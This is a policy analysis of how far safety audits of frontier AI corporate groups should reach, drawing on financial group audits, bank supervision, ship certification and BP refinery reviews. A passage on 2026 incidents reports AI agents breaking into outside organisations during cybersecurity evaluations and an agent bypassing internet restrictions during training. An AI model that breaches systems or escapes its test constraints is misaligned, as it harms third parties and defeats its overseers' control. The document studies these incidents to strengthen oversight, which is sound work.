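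An audit should examine funding when it gives the funder influence. Lab earns far less than it spends, so someone else must cover the difference. If Parent does, and can withhold the money until Lab completes its safety tests, Parent holds a control. The auditor can leave out a bank that lends to Parent on ordinary terms, because the bank has no such control.

An auditor should establish who can stop a training run, in more detail than managers usually give. Parent's board has the authority to halt a run, but its members may take two days to meet. A Cloud engineer could cut off the computers in minutes but might need permission. Someone at Lab may be the only person who knows that anything is wrong. The auditor should ask when each of them last carried out or rehearsed a shutdown. Asking these people can reveal a fault before any site visit, such as Lab and Cloud each assuming that the other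 would act.

A control is "needed" if the group could not support one of its safety claims without it. Suppose Lab claims that only 12 people can copy the weights. If Cloud's access system failed, that claim might be false, so the auditor must include Cloud. Products' billing system is not needed, because its failure would cause wrong invoices but would not affect any safety claim. It would be needed if Products also used billing records to check who was asking for a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

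Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to give the reason for each exclusion, such as limited resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. Omitting an office with no connection to frontier work is harmless, but they think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. If Cloud turns the auditor away, the auditor should therefore report the refusal and treat Lab's claim about the weights as unsupported.

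### The hypothetical group, activity by activity

The group's basic facts aren't enough to determine every answer, so the table assumes that Parent funds Lab, Lab trains its models on Cloud's computers, Lab's staff use new models to write code before those models are released, and the contractor runs its tests on its own machines.

| Activity | Who performs it | Who funds it | Who can stop it | Include |
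|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lab | Parent | Lab; Cloud, by cutting off the computers; Parent's board | Lab, Cloud, Parent |
| Weight storage | Cloud | Lab, through fees | Cloud, by blocking access; Lab, by withdrawing permissions | Cloud, Lab |
| Evaluation | Lab and the contractor | Lab | Lab; the contractor, for tests on its own machines | Lab, contractor |
| Internal use | Lab | Parent, through Lab's budget | Lab; Cloud, by cutting off the computers | Lab, Cloud |
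| Release | Products, after Lab hands over the model | Products | Lab, before the handover; Products, afterwards; Parent, at either stage | Lab, Products, Parent |
| Incident response | Whoever notices the problem, then the company that can contain it | Each company pays for its own staff | Parent, by overruling a shutdown | All five |

In incident response, the danger is that somebody will prevent a shutdown, so the auditor needs to know who has the power to overrule the engineers and whether anyone has used it.

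All four companies and the contractor end up inside the boundary, but the auditor doesn't need to examine everything they do.

| Company | What the auditor examines | What the auditor leaves out, with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Conditions on funding, decisions about training and release, power to overrule | Tax and investor relations, because no safety claim depends on them |
| Lab | Models, systems and governance for all frontier work, including internal use | Office administration, unless it controls access to buildings or accounts |
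| Cloud | Who can reach the weights, how Lab uses the computers, how quickly Cloud can cut off a run | Data centres with no route to the weights or the training computers, after the auditor has checked this |
| Products | Safety settings at release, monitoring for misuse, ability to withdraw a model | Marketing and ordinary billing, because neither controls who can use a dangerous capability |
| Contractor | The tests it runs for Lab, how it isolates them, how it reports problems | Work for other clients, because it is confidential and unrelated to Lab's models |

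This audit would cover many companies but fairly few sites. Suppose, as before, that the 25 sites are one training site, eight data centres and 16 offices. If two data centres hold the weights or run the training, and two offices house the teams that release and monitor models, the auditor would visit those four sites and the training site, as well as Parent's board and the contractor. That is five of the 25 sites.

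The auditor should phrase each exclusion so that another auditor could check it. For example, the auditor could write "We excluded six data centres because Cloud's network records for March showed no route from them to the weights" instead of "We excluded non-critical facilities". The specific version gives the reason, the evidence and a date after which the evidence might no longer hold.

### Testing the boundary against real incidents

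Several incidents in 2026 show how much an audit limited to products would miss. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act over many steps, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

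According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes an incident during training, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September and OpenAI stopped the run.

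No customer was using a product in any of these cases, so an auditor who examined only how the companies sold their models could have correctly found no problems there. Even an auditor who read the evaluation results might have missed the problem by treating evaluations only as evidence about a model. Evaluations can also cause harm, so an auditor needs to ask what the model could access during a test as well as how it scored.

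Outsiders' access to records strongly affected what they could establish. In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR could hardly have produced those figures without records of what the agents did, which an auditor with access only to OpenAI's products would not have had. But METR's report came about six weeks after the attack, and the published account of the earlier breaches came from Anthropic itself.

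These incidents are strong evidence that an audit should cover more than products, but weaker evidence that it should cover the whole group. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the activities themselves, so an audit of each developer could have covered them. The reports don't establish that a parent or sister company was responsible for a control that failed.

Contractors are a harder case for a developer-only audit. Irregular, for example, is an outside firm that assesses models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Gomez and colleagues. When such a firm runs a test on its own machines, the developer may know the model's score without knowing whether the test was properly isolated. An auditor who stayed inside the developer's offices would know no more than the developer. That is why the procedure includes a contractor that controls a test, even though the group doesn't own it. (Who should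 answer for a failed test is a separate question from who should open its records.)

### Would a narrower audit be better?

The simplest alternative is to audit Lab alone. It has one management team and one set of records, and it is the company that owes the statutory duties in Illinois. Auditing only Lab would also cost less, expose less confidential information and take less of the auditor's limited attention.

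An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add 0.25% to the average of $400 million a year that Lab spends on AI development, though it would take a tenth of Lab's yearly revenue. If including the other companies doubled the price, the audit would add 0.5%. These figures leave out the time that the group's own staff would spend, and they are rough because Brundage and colleagues did not estimate prices for corporate groups. A group this rich can probably afford the wider audit. A small developer with two subsidiaries might not be able to, because some costs, such as negotiating the terms, stay much the same however small the company is.

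Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Each additional company in the audit gives the auditor access to more passwords, network plans and security weaknesses, and a firm that holds all of them is an attractive target for attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend that developers vet reviewers, restrict each person to the files needed for a task, and record what everyone reads. Brundage and colleagues add that different auditors can examine different areas, and that the most sensitive material can stay on the company's premises.

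The auditor also needs less secret information than the objection implies. To check who can copy the weights, an auditor has to see access records and watch someone without permission try to copy them and fail, but doesn't need a copy of the weights. Leaving Cloud out of the audit would keep its security details from the auditor, but would leave Lab's promise to protect the weights unchecked.

The third objection is that a wider audit leaves the auditor too little time for each company. Suppose the budget covers 100 working days. An auditor of Lab alone could spend all of them on the models, the training and the people who decide what is safe. A group auditor might spend 65 days on Lab, 20 on Cloud, and 15 on Products, the contractor and Parent combined, so Lab would get about a third less of the auditor's time.

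The value of this exchange depends on what the last 35 days at Lab would have revealed. The first few days at Cloud might show that hundreds of people could copy the weights, which auditors would be unlikely to discover at Lab however long they spent there. But an expert in biological weapons who could have spent those days checking Lab's tests would be little use in a data centre. It is therefore better to divide the budget by type of expertise and protect time at Lab first. Auditors also tend to examine what is easiest to see, as Brundage and colleagues warn, and could spend too many days on Products' tidy sales procedures.

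A group can get most of the benefit of both approaches by making Lab the subject of the audit and giving the auditor the right to examine any control Lab relies on, even if another company in the group runs it. If Lab relies on Cloud to protect the weights, the auditor would examine only how Cloud protects them. This would fit the existing statutes more easily than an audit of all four companies, and it would keep Products' unrelated business out of the audit.

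Reporting to Lab's managers works less well when the problem is at Parent. Suppose the auditor learns that Parent's board twice overruled Lab's safety staff to bring forward a release. The auditor could describe this in a report about Lab, but Lab's managers couldn't correct it, because they take orders from that board. The report should therefore also go to Parent's directors, who should have to reply in writing to any finding about their own decisions.

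## How do other industries audit a parent whose subsidiaries carry the risk?

Other industries have long had parent companies that do little dangerous work themselves but own subsidiaries that do much of it. In a financial audit, one auditor is responsible for the whole group. American bank supervisors oversee a bank's parent as well as the bank. Shipping authorities certify the company that runs a fleet and also each of its ships. In the oil industry, an expert panel examined BP after an explosion killed 15 people, and found that corporate management had misjudged the danger at the company's refineries.

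Appointing a single lead auditor would be the easiest of these practices for frontier AI groups to adopt. Supervising the parent would need new law, and two-level certificates would need a standard that nobody has agreed on yet.

### One auditor for the whole group

A group's financial statements combine the accounts of the parent and its subsidiaries as if they were a single business. The group auditor, who gives an opinion on those statements, may never visit most of the subsidiaries. Other auditors, sometimes from other firms, often do the work there.

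The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, sets the international rules for this arrangement. It applies to financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023. Under ISA 600, the group auditor decides how to divide the group into components, each of which can be a company, a department, an activity or a combination of these. Three similar companies under the same managers can form one component, and so can an office that processes payments for the whole group. An auditor of an AI group could likewise treat the protection of the model weights as one component, even though Lab grants the permissions and Cloud runs the servers.

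The partner who leads the audit can delegate tasks but remains responsible for the result. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Before accepting the job, the partner decides whether the auditors can expect to obtain enough evidence. The parent's managers must agree to give them unrestricted access to people in the group.
2. The group auditor chooses which components to examine and what to do at each.
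3. The partner checks that the component auditors are competent, independent and willing to cooperate, and decides how closely to supervise them, taking account of where the risk is highest.
4. The component auditors report errors, weak controls, suspected fraud, breaches of the law and their overall conclusions.
5. The group auditor judges whether their work is good enough, and arranges more if it isn't.

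The published report normally doesn't mention the component auditors. If the law requires a mention, the report must include a statement that the mention doesn't reduce the responsibility of the lead partner or the partner's firm. An investor who relied on a wrong opinion therefore knows which firm gave it.

The access rule would make the biggest difference in an AI group. In Illinois, Lab's auditor has no right to enter Cloud. A group auditor would get Parent's agreement to provide access before starting, and Parent could order Cloud to cooperate. If Parent's managers blocked access to evidence the auditor needed to form any opinion, IAASB would require the auditor to refuse the job or withdraw. An auditor who cannot legally withdraw must do as much of the audit as possible and then decline to give an opinion. The rule is less strict when the obstacle is outside the managers' control, such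 as a war or a foreign secrecy law, because the auditor may be able to find the evidence elsewhere.

### Why revenue is a poor guide to danger

Lab earns $10 million of the hypothetical group's $1,110 million in revenue, or about 0.9%, yet it trains every frontier model. An auditor who started with the largest company and stopped after covering 99% of revenue would examine Cloud and Products but not Lab.

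Under ISA 600, auditors choose which components of a group to examine by the risk of a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. They consider a company's size along with other factors, such as whether the group has just bought it, whether its business has changed, and whether earlier audits found weak controls there. A company with few operations may still need attention because it owns much of the group's land.

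Even a financial auditor would probably examine Lab closely, because it spends an average of $400 million a year on AI development, or 36% of the group's revenue. But the financial auditor would check whether the accounts record that spending correctly. An AI auditor can also focus on the parts of the group that carry the most risk, but has to assess the risk of catastrophe rather than misstatement.

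That replacement is difficult because accountants can express their risk in money. Suppose the group auditor plans the work to catch errors totalling $8 million or more. If the auditors of Lab, Cloud and Products each ignored anything below that figure, three errors of $7 million could go uncorrected and total $21 million. IAASB calls this aggregation risk, and requires the group auditor to set a lower figure for each component, which might be $5 million for Cloud, $4 million for Products and $3 million for Lab. The component figures can add up to more than $8 million, as these do, because the auditor sets them by judgement and doesn't have to divide up the total.

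Safety faults can combine across companies too. Lab might be slow to cancel the permissions of people who leave, while Cloud keeps its access logs for only a week. Each fault might look minor to the auditor who found it, but together they could let a former employee copy the weights without leaving a lasting record. Safety faults can't be measured in dollars or another common unit, so a lead auditor can't set a threshold and add up the faults that fall below it. Component auditors would have to report every fault in an important control, including those they considered harmless.

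It is too early to tell how well the revised standard works, because the first full-year audits under it covered financial years ending in December 2024 or later. Audits under the earlier rules evidently had weaknesses, since IAASB's chair, Tom Seidenstein, said that regulators had identified group audits as an area "requiring attention", according to The Accountant. South Africa's IRBA adopted the revised standard in 2022. India's audit regulator, NFRA, proposed bringing its own standard, "Using the Work of Another Auditor", into line with it in *Proposed Revision in SA 600 for Public Comments* (2024). Their support reflects a judgement that the revised standard is well designed and doesn't show that it catches more errors.

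### Banks: supervising the parent

The U.S. Code defines a bank holding company as any company that controls a bank or another bank holding company, so the definition covers every parent up the chain. The July text of the federal AI bill, by contrast, seems to leave out a developer's direct parent.

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and considers each group as a whole, which is called consolidated supervision. Each bank also has its own main federal supervisor, which may be a different agency. An examiner at one bank can check its loans in detail but may not notice that a sister company has borrowed heavily and will soon need rescuing. The group's supervisor can see that borrowing but knows less about the bank's loans. Both are public officials who, unlike private auditors, can order a company to change what it does.

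Federal agencies must also require a bank holding company to serve as a "source of financial strength" for its banks, according to the text in Justia's *Source of strength* (2020). The law places a similar duty on other companies that control an insured bank, so a parent can't avoid it by not being a bank holding company. FindLaw's *Source of strength* gives the phrase's meaning as the ability to provide financial help to the bank if it is in distress. This falls short of a guarantee, and the definition doesn't fix how much a parent must pay or when.

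Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 even though the Federal Reserve supervised both the bank and its parent, SVB Financial Group, and the parent had a duty to support the bank. The parent filed for bankruptcy a week later. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. One failure doesn't show that the system is useless, since parents that successfully support weak banks attract little attention. But a parent whose main asset is the bank has few resources left to support it when the bank collapses.

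Parent is better placed to fund Lab, because it can draw on Cloud and Products. Lab needs the money because its revenue leaves roughly $390 million a year of AI spending for Parent to cover. If Parent cut the budget after a bad year, Lab's managers might dismiss the security staff who protect the model weights before the researchers who train the next model. A duty modelled on banking could require Parent to keep paying for security, evaluation and monitoring for as long as the group holds a dangerous model, even if Lab stopped training new ones.

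Money would be less useful after an AI disaster than after a bank failure. Enough cash can repay every depositor, but it can't recover stolen weights. (Whether victims could make Parent pay for their losses is a separate question for the courts.) A source-of-strength duty in AI would therefore have to work mostly before anything went wrong, so a supervisor would need to check the safety budget regularly, not just confirm that Parent is rich.

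A supervisor of AI parent companies would also face a wider mix of businesses than a bank supervisor does, because American law limits what else a bank holding company may own. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* covers those limits and the rules on control. Someone supervising all of SpaceX for AI safety would have to decide how much of its rocket business mattered.

### Ships: two levels of certificate

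Under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, the company that runs a ship holds a Document of Compliance, which covers its safety management system. Each ship carries a Safety Management Certificate, which shows that the company and crew follow that system on board. The country where the ship is registered issues both documents or authorises a classification society, which inspects ships, to issue them. IACS's *Procedural Requirements for ISM Code Certification* sets common procedures for these societies to audit both the company and its ships, and to respond when port inspectors find problems.

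A company other than the corporate parent can hold the document. The Irish Statute Book defines "Company" as the ship's owner, or another organisation, such as a manager or charterer, that has taken over the ship's operation and agreed to accept every duty under the ISM Code. So when an owner hires a manager, someone is still responsible for each duty. If AI law used this definition, Lab could hand its safety duties to Cloud only if Cloud accepted all of them. Parent could stay outside the scheme because it operates nothing, so the ISM Code is a better model for assigning operational duties than for supervising shareholders.

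The Code also connects the ships to the top of the company through one person, the "designated person ashore." The *Draft Merchant Shipping (Safety Management) Rules, 2026*, from India's Ministry of Ports, Shipping and Waterways, describe this person as having direct access to the highest level of management and the authority to monitor safety on each vessel. An equivalent at Lab could take a concern about a training run to the people who control the budget without asking Lab's managers first.

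The company has to request a check of its document every year, within three months of the anniversary. Under the amendments from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the authorities should withdraw the document if the company doesn't request the check, or if they find evidence of major failures to follow the Code. They should then withdraw the certificates of the company's ships too, according to EduMaritime's *ISM Certification and Verification*. A company with 40 ships could therefore lose permission to run all of them because of major failures in one office.

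British law is more flexible. Under *The Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2014* (2014), the ships' certificates lose their validity along with the company's document only if the official notice specifies this. The flexibility is sensible because stopping a whole fleet at once could strand crews and cargo, but it also gives a large company something to bargain over.

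Authorities sometimes withdraw a company's document. The Marine Administration of Antigua & Barbuda's *Shipmanagement Company DOC withdrawn following Safety and Crew Welfare Concerns* describes a small British ship manager that failed to report an accident in which two sailors needed hospital treatment. Investigators found that the company had also broken promises it made during its first assessment, and the authority withdrew its interim document. Because the case involved a small company with an interim document, it doesn't show that an authority would do the same to one of the world's largest fleets. It also doesn't show that the Code has reduced accidents.

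In an AI version, a training site or data centre would match the ship more closely than a model would, because it has an address, a staff and doors that an inspector can test. A ship stays much the same between inspections and can't be in two places, whereas developers update models often and anyone with the weights can copy them. Lab could hold the company document, with separate certificates for the training site and for each data centre that stores weights. Each certificate would have to name the company that runs the site, because Cloud, not Lab, runs the data centres.

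This would differ from the multi-site rules for ISO/IEC 42001, under which the whole organisation can lose its certificate if one site stops meeting the conditions. A two-level scheme could withdraw one data centre's certificate while the rest of the group carried on, and reserve withdrawal of the group's certificate for management failures. Inspectors might be more willing to act against a single site if they knew the decision wouldn't automatically shut down the others.

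### Refineries: what headquarters missed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) urged BP to commission an independent review of how its headquarters oversaw its American refineries. BP funded the review, as Merritt acknowledged in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, but the reviewers alone decided its conclusions. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the group, which became known as the Baker Panel.

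The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. The Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce and held a public meeting near each refinery. Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries, comparing written procedures with what people did. At Whiting, Indiana, they found one hazard so urgent that they warned the refinery's staff immediately. The Panel did not try to establish who was to blame for the Texas City explosion, so its report is better evidence about how oversight fails than about what caused the explosion.

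BP had judged the safety of its refineries mainly by injury rates, which mostly reflect falls, vehicle accidents and other events that hurt one person at a time. Explosions depend on different conditions, such as corroded pipes and faulty alarms. When injury rates improved, managers took this as a sign that the risk of a major accident was under control. An AI group could make the same mistake if Parent's board judged Lab's safety mainly by customer complaints about harmful answers. Complaints might fall while Lab became worse at controlling its most capable unreleased model.

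Reports also lost detail on the way up. Staff at the level above each refinery combined its figures with figures from elsewhere, so the formal reports that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed each refinery separately. The same could happen with the hypothetical group's 25 sites. If 24 of them passed every safety check and the training site passed only 40%, Parent's board would see what looked like an excellent average of 97.6%.

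BP did audit its refineries, but the Panel criticised the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits, BP's reliance on its own staff to conduct them, and the limited review of their findings. The audits focused on whether the refineries had the management systems the law required, and BP did not appear to use the audits to check whether those systems made the refineries safer. A certification auditor who checks that Lab has a procedure for approving models, but not whether the procedure ever stops a bad one, would repeat this error.

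Even when audits found the right problems, BP didn't always fix them. Nine of the 11 compliance reviews the Panel looked at from the five refineries contained findings about inspecting, testing or maintaining equipment. Some findings came back in later audits, which suggested that managers had fixed the symptoms but not the causes. An auditor of an AI group should therefore start with the previous audit's findings and ask for proof that someone corrected each one.

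BP left responsibility unclear between headquarters and its refineries. It gave refinery managers a great deal of freedom without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety (preventing major leaks, fires and explosions), and those managers changed often. Headquarters sent so many new initiatives that they overloaded refinery staff, but it did not effectively hold managers to account for the results. BP had many process safety specialists but no senior leader for process safety in its refining business.

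BP's board relied on what executives told it. From 1999 to 2005, a board committee received annual safety reports that discussed process safety, but the Panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish regular progress reports. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, CSB went further in one respect by calling on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

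These reforms did not prevent later disasters. *BP Rides and Fails Again* (Barab, 2024) treats Texas City, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion and a 2022 fire near Toledo, Ohio, as parts of one long failure to learn. Deepwater Horizon, which killed 11 people, is weak evidence about the Panel's advice, which concerned refineries, not offshore drilling. The Toledo fire is stronger evidence because it happened at one of the five refineries the Panel had examined. It killed two brothers who worked there and caused about $597 million in property damage, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (CSB, 2024).

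AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reported CSB's finding that the Toledo refinery had not learned from Texas City or from its own 2019 incident. Operators faced more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. At the peak, 281 sounded within ten minutes, although people can respond to only about ten in that time. The reforms may have prevented other accidents, so one fire 15 years later doesn't prove that they achieved nothing. But a monitor appointed in 2007 for the minimum five years would have left a decade before the fire. A frontier AI group that accepted outside supervision for a fixed period after an accident might also become less careful once it ended.

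### Which features would transfer

| Feature | How well it would transfer | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| One lead auditor who answers for the whole group | Well | Parent's written agreement to give access to every company |
| Public supervision of the parent | Well in principle | A law that gives Parent duties, and a supervisor with technical staff |
| Separate certificates for the company and each site | Partly | An agreed standard for sites, and a rule on which changes require a new inspection |

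A lead auditor could hire a security firm to examine Cloud and biology experts to examine Lab's tests, as a group auditor uses component auditors, and then sign one opinion. That opinion would cover the handover between Lab and Cloud, so no auditor could later claim it was another's job. The arrangement would also help with independence. Under IAASB's rules, component auditors must meet the ethical requirements for the group audit, and the lead auditor can't use the work of one who breaches them and doesn't correct the breach. The Illinois Act may not exclude a firm that earns large consulting fees from Cloud, but an AI standard could apply a similar rule to it.

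Financial auditing also partly addresses the worry about confidentiality, because the lead auditor can sometimes rely on a summary of a component auditor's work without reading all the files. The security firm could keep Cloud's network plans and send only its conclusions. But BP's experience shows that summaries can hide problems, so the firm should report each serious fault separately and name the site where it was found.

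AI auditors should also depart from ISA 600 by naming the specialists in their reports. An investor can usually assume that a large accounting firm knows how to audit a subsidiary. But few people are qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so readers need to know whether one of them took part in the audit. The lead auditor could name the specialists and still accept full responsibility, as financial auditors already do where the law requires them to mention other auditors.

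If an auditor finds that Parent's board rushed a release, the auditor can only report it, whereas a public supervisor could order the board to stop. But supervisors can be slow, lack expertise, or fail to act on a problem they know about, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. A legislature could start with modest duties for Parent that don't require the supervisor to understand every model, such as paying for Lab's safety work, receiving separate figures for each high-risk site, and replying to findings about its own decisions.

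Two-level certificates are the hardest to copy for AI. Their value depends on the lower-level certificate showing that a site meets set requirements, and inspectors have no agreed list of what a training site must have. Until such a list exists, a site certificate could easily add no assurance to the parent's.

### What AI auditors lack

The missing list is one example of a wider lack of settled standards. A financial auditor checks accounts against published rules that the company didn't write, while an AI auditor often has only the developer's own framework to check against. If that framework is weak, putting a lead auditor in charge wouldn't strengthen it.

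AI auditors also have no equivalent of materiality, the threshold at which a fault is serious enough to change the auditor's opinion. An AI Assurance Level indicates how deeply an auditor looked and doesn't set such a threshold. The nearest substitute is the scoping procedure's test of whether the group could still support its safety claims if a control failed. Because the result is yes or no, the test can identify serious faults but can't rank them. Auditors would have to explain their ranking in words, and competent auditors would probably disagree about it.

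The lack of past failures to learn from will take longest to fix. Refineries have had fires for more than a century, and engineers know roughly how fast pipes corrode and how often to inspect them. Most serious incidents at frontier AI developers are recent, and outsiders know about many of them only because the developer or its victim chose to disclose them. An auditor can't yet say which weaknesses usually come before a theft of model weights, or how often they do.

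A long record of incidents isn't enough on its own. CSB's digest for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City quotes the safety writer Trevor Kletz, who said that accidents happen because "we do not use available knowledge". BP had a series of incidents at Grangemouth in Scotland in 2000, and the Panel found that it had not fully applied the lessons in the United States. As a first step in an AI group, whenever one company has an incident or a near miss, the lead auditor could ask every other company with a similar control to show what it changed as a result.

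## What happens to audits and certificates when a group is reorganised?

A reorganisation can make an accurate certificate or audit report misleading. Certified companies must tell their certification body about important changes, and the body then decides whether to make an extra visit. In Illinois and under the July text of the federal bill, some changes of ownership require a new filing, but a reorganisation doesn't automatically require a new audit.

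Suppose an auditor examines the hypothetical group in March and correctly includes Lab's training site, the data centres that hold the weights, and Products' release team. In June, Parent sets up a new subsidiary, Lab Two, and gives it 40 researchers and its own data centre. The report is still accurate for March, but a customer who reads it in September learns nothing about Lab Two, where the group now trains its most capable model, and the next yearly audit is six months away.

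### What a certified company has to report

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body's contract must require the client to report, without delay, any change that could affect whether its management system still meets the standard it is certified against. Examples include changes in ownership, legal status, key managers, sites or the scope of the certified work. The certification body can respond by carrying out a special audit at short notice, narrowing the certificate's scope, or suspending the certificate while the client fixes the problem.

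This works only for changes that affect the certified system. If the group's only certificate covers Products' sales platform, Products may have nothing to report when Parent creates Lab Two.

IAF's document on transferring certificates, MD 2, covers moves from one certification body to another. It doesn't let a group pass Lab's certificate to Lab Two. It applies after a takeover if the buyer wants its own certification body to take over the new subsidiary's certificate. That body must first review recent audit reports, complaints and open nonconformities. It can't accept a suspended certificate, and it can't issue its own certificate until the client has corrected every major nonconformity. These rules make it harder for a buyer to escape a bad finding by changing auditors.

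### When a group buys a developer

Suppose Parent buys Newlab, an independent developer that has already trained a frontier model and earns $10 million a year. Parent's certificate doesn't cover Newlab until the certification body has decided what checks Newlab needs and added its sites. Newlab's legal duties may start sooner, because Parent's companies become its affiliates and their revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

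The table assumes that the deal closes on 14 March 2029, that both laws are then in force as written, and that Parent counts as an affiliate despite the drafting fault in the federal definition.

| | Illinois | Federal bill, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Newlab first qualifies | 14 March | 1 April, the next monthly calculation |
| Framework due | 14 March | 30 June |
| Disclosure statement due | 14 March | 30 June |
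| Audit duty | Begins 12 June | Auditor hired by 30 June |

The Illinois General Assembly gave newly qualifying developers 90 days before the audit duty begins, but no grace period for the framework or the disclosure statement, so Newlab would need both ready on the day of the sale. The US House bill allows 90 days for all three.

The Illinois dates also depend on whether Parent's 2028 revenue counts, since Parent didn't own Newlab that year. The Act refers to the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding calendar year, but doesn't specify when companies must be affiliates. If only companies that were affiliates in 2028 counted, Newlab wouldn't qualify until January 2030.

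SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor shows that two companies can start developing models together well before one owns the other. In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion for the two companies to work together, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). By June, Cursor employees had spent weeks in xAI's offices working on a joint model (The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). In July, the companies launched Grok 4.5, the first model from that collaboration. The purchase did not take effect until 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

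An auditor who set the audit's scope by ownership in July would have left out Cursor, even though its staff were helping to build the model. The auditor should have set the scope by who had access to the work. Getting answers became easier in August, because SpaceX could then order Cursor to open its records instead of asking for its consent.

Soon after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that its models would no longer be available on Cursor from November because it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). We found no public statement about what the purchase meant for SpaceX's or Cursor's certificates, safety frameworks or regulatory filings.

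On 3 September 2026, Nvidia signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, and it expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Until then, Nvidia can't bring Hugging Face's sites under a group certificate merely by announcing the deal. Afterwards, a group audit would have to consider a new risk, that someone could secretly alter a popular model and harm many of its users. Thieves have little reason to steal the more than three million models that Hugging Face hosts, because anyone can download them, but over 200,000 companies use the platform and could be exposed to altered models.

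The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. That question is about competition, and we found no public evidence that any authority has asked how the purchase would affect safety audits, or that either company has changed a certificate because of it.

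### When the developer merges into another company

If Lab merged into Cloud, Lab would cease to exist and Cloud would become the frontier developer. Lab's certificate would name a defunct company, so the certification body would have to decide whether the same management system had survived under Cloud before issuing a new certificate. The statutory auditor would no longer need a sister company's permission to examine the weights, because they would now belong to the regulated company.

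News reports often call any combination of two businesses a merger, so an auditor has to check what legally happened. When SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, Nevada filings listed SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, the owner that runs it (Newser, 2026). The holding company also changed its legal form, from X.AI Holdings Corp. to X.AI Holdings LLC, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. After xAI's name changed in July, any document that was correct about xAI in January would have given the wrong owner, legal form and business name.

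The Decoder reported that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data training staff, and that Musk had brought in people from Tesla and from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. The staff changes could matter more to an auditor than the new name, since a control may stop working when the person who operated it leaves.

SpaceX's takeover of xAI probably made little difference to the revenue tests. Musk controlled both companies beforehand, and under the Illinois definition an individual can be the common controller, so SpaceX's revenue would already have counted towards xAI's total. The disclosure duty would have had more effect if it had been in force. xAI would have had to renew its statement when its ownership changed, and probably again when it took a new name, because the statement must list both.

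We found no public record that xAI revised a safety framework, changed a certificate or notified a safety regulator because of the takeover. This isn't evidence of a breach, because the Illinois filing duty hadn't begun and xAI may have had no certificate to change.

### When the work moves but the owner stays the same

Lab Two would be a new frontier developer with a new 90-day period before its audit duty began. In Illinois, it would be unclear whether Lab still had duties for its older models, because the Act defines a developer using the present tense, "trains". The federal bill uses "has trained", so Lab would remain a developer after it stopped training models. Parent could delay each audit by creating a new subsidiary every year, and leave the previous subsidiary with audit findings it had no staff to correct, but it couldn't avoid audits indefinitely.

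If Lab moves its weights from Cloud to another affiliate's servers, it may not have to renew its disclosure statement, even if the new building is less secure, because the move doesn't change who owns the weights. It would have to renew the statement if it transferred ownership of the model to Parent, even if the weights stayed where they were. The framework rules partly cover this gap. If the move requires a material change to Lab's framework, Lab must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

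Work can be easier to audit if Lab passes it to a contractor rather than an affiliate, because the Illinois audit expressly covers contractors but not affiliates. If Lab hired an outside firm to train a frontier model, Lab would still be a developer because it initiated the training, and the firm would probably be one too because it did the training. If the contractor only handled storage or evaluation, normally only Lab would have the statutory duties, so its contract should give the auditor access and require the contractor to report any further subcontracting. Lab's certification body would also need to know if the contractor took over certified work.

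A joint venture raises a different problem, because it may have no controller. Suppose two technology companies each own half of a laboratory, and neither can act without the other's consent. Illinois counts a joint venture as a "person", so the laboratory could be a frontier developer. But if neither owner controls it, the Act doesn't add their revenue to its own, and it could fall below the revenue threshold even if both owners have very large revenues. A regulator could argue that the owners control it jointly, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

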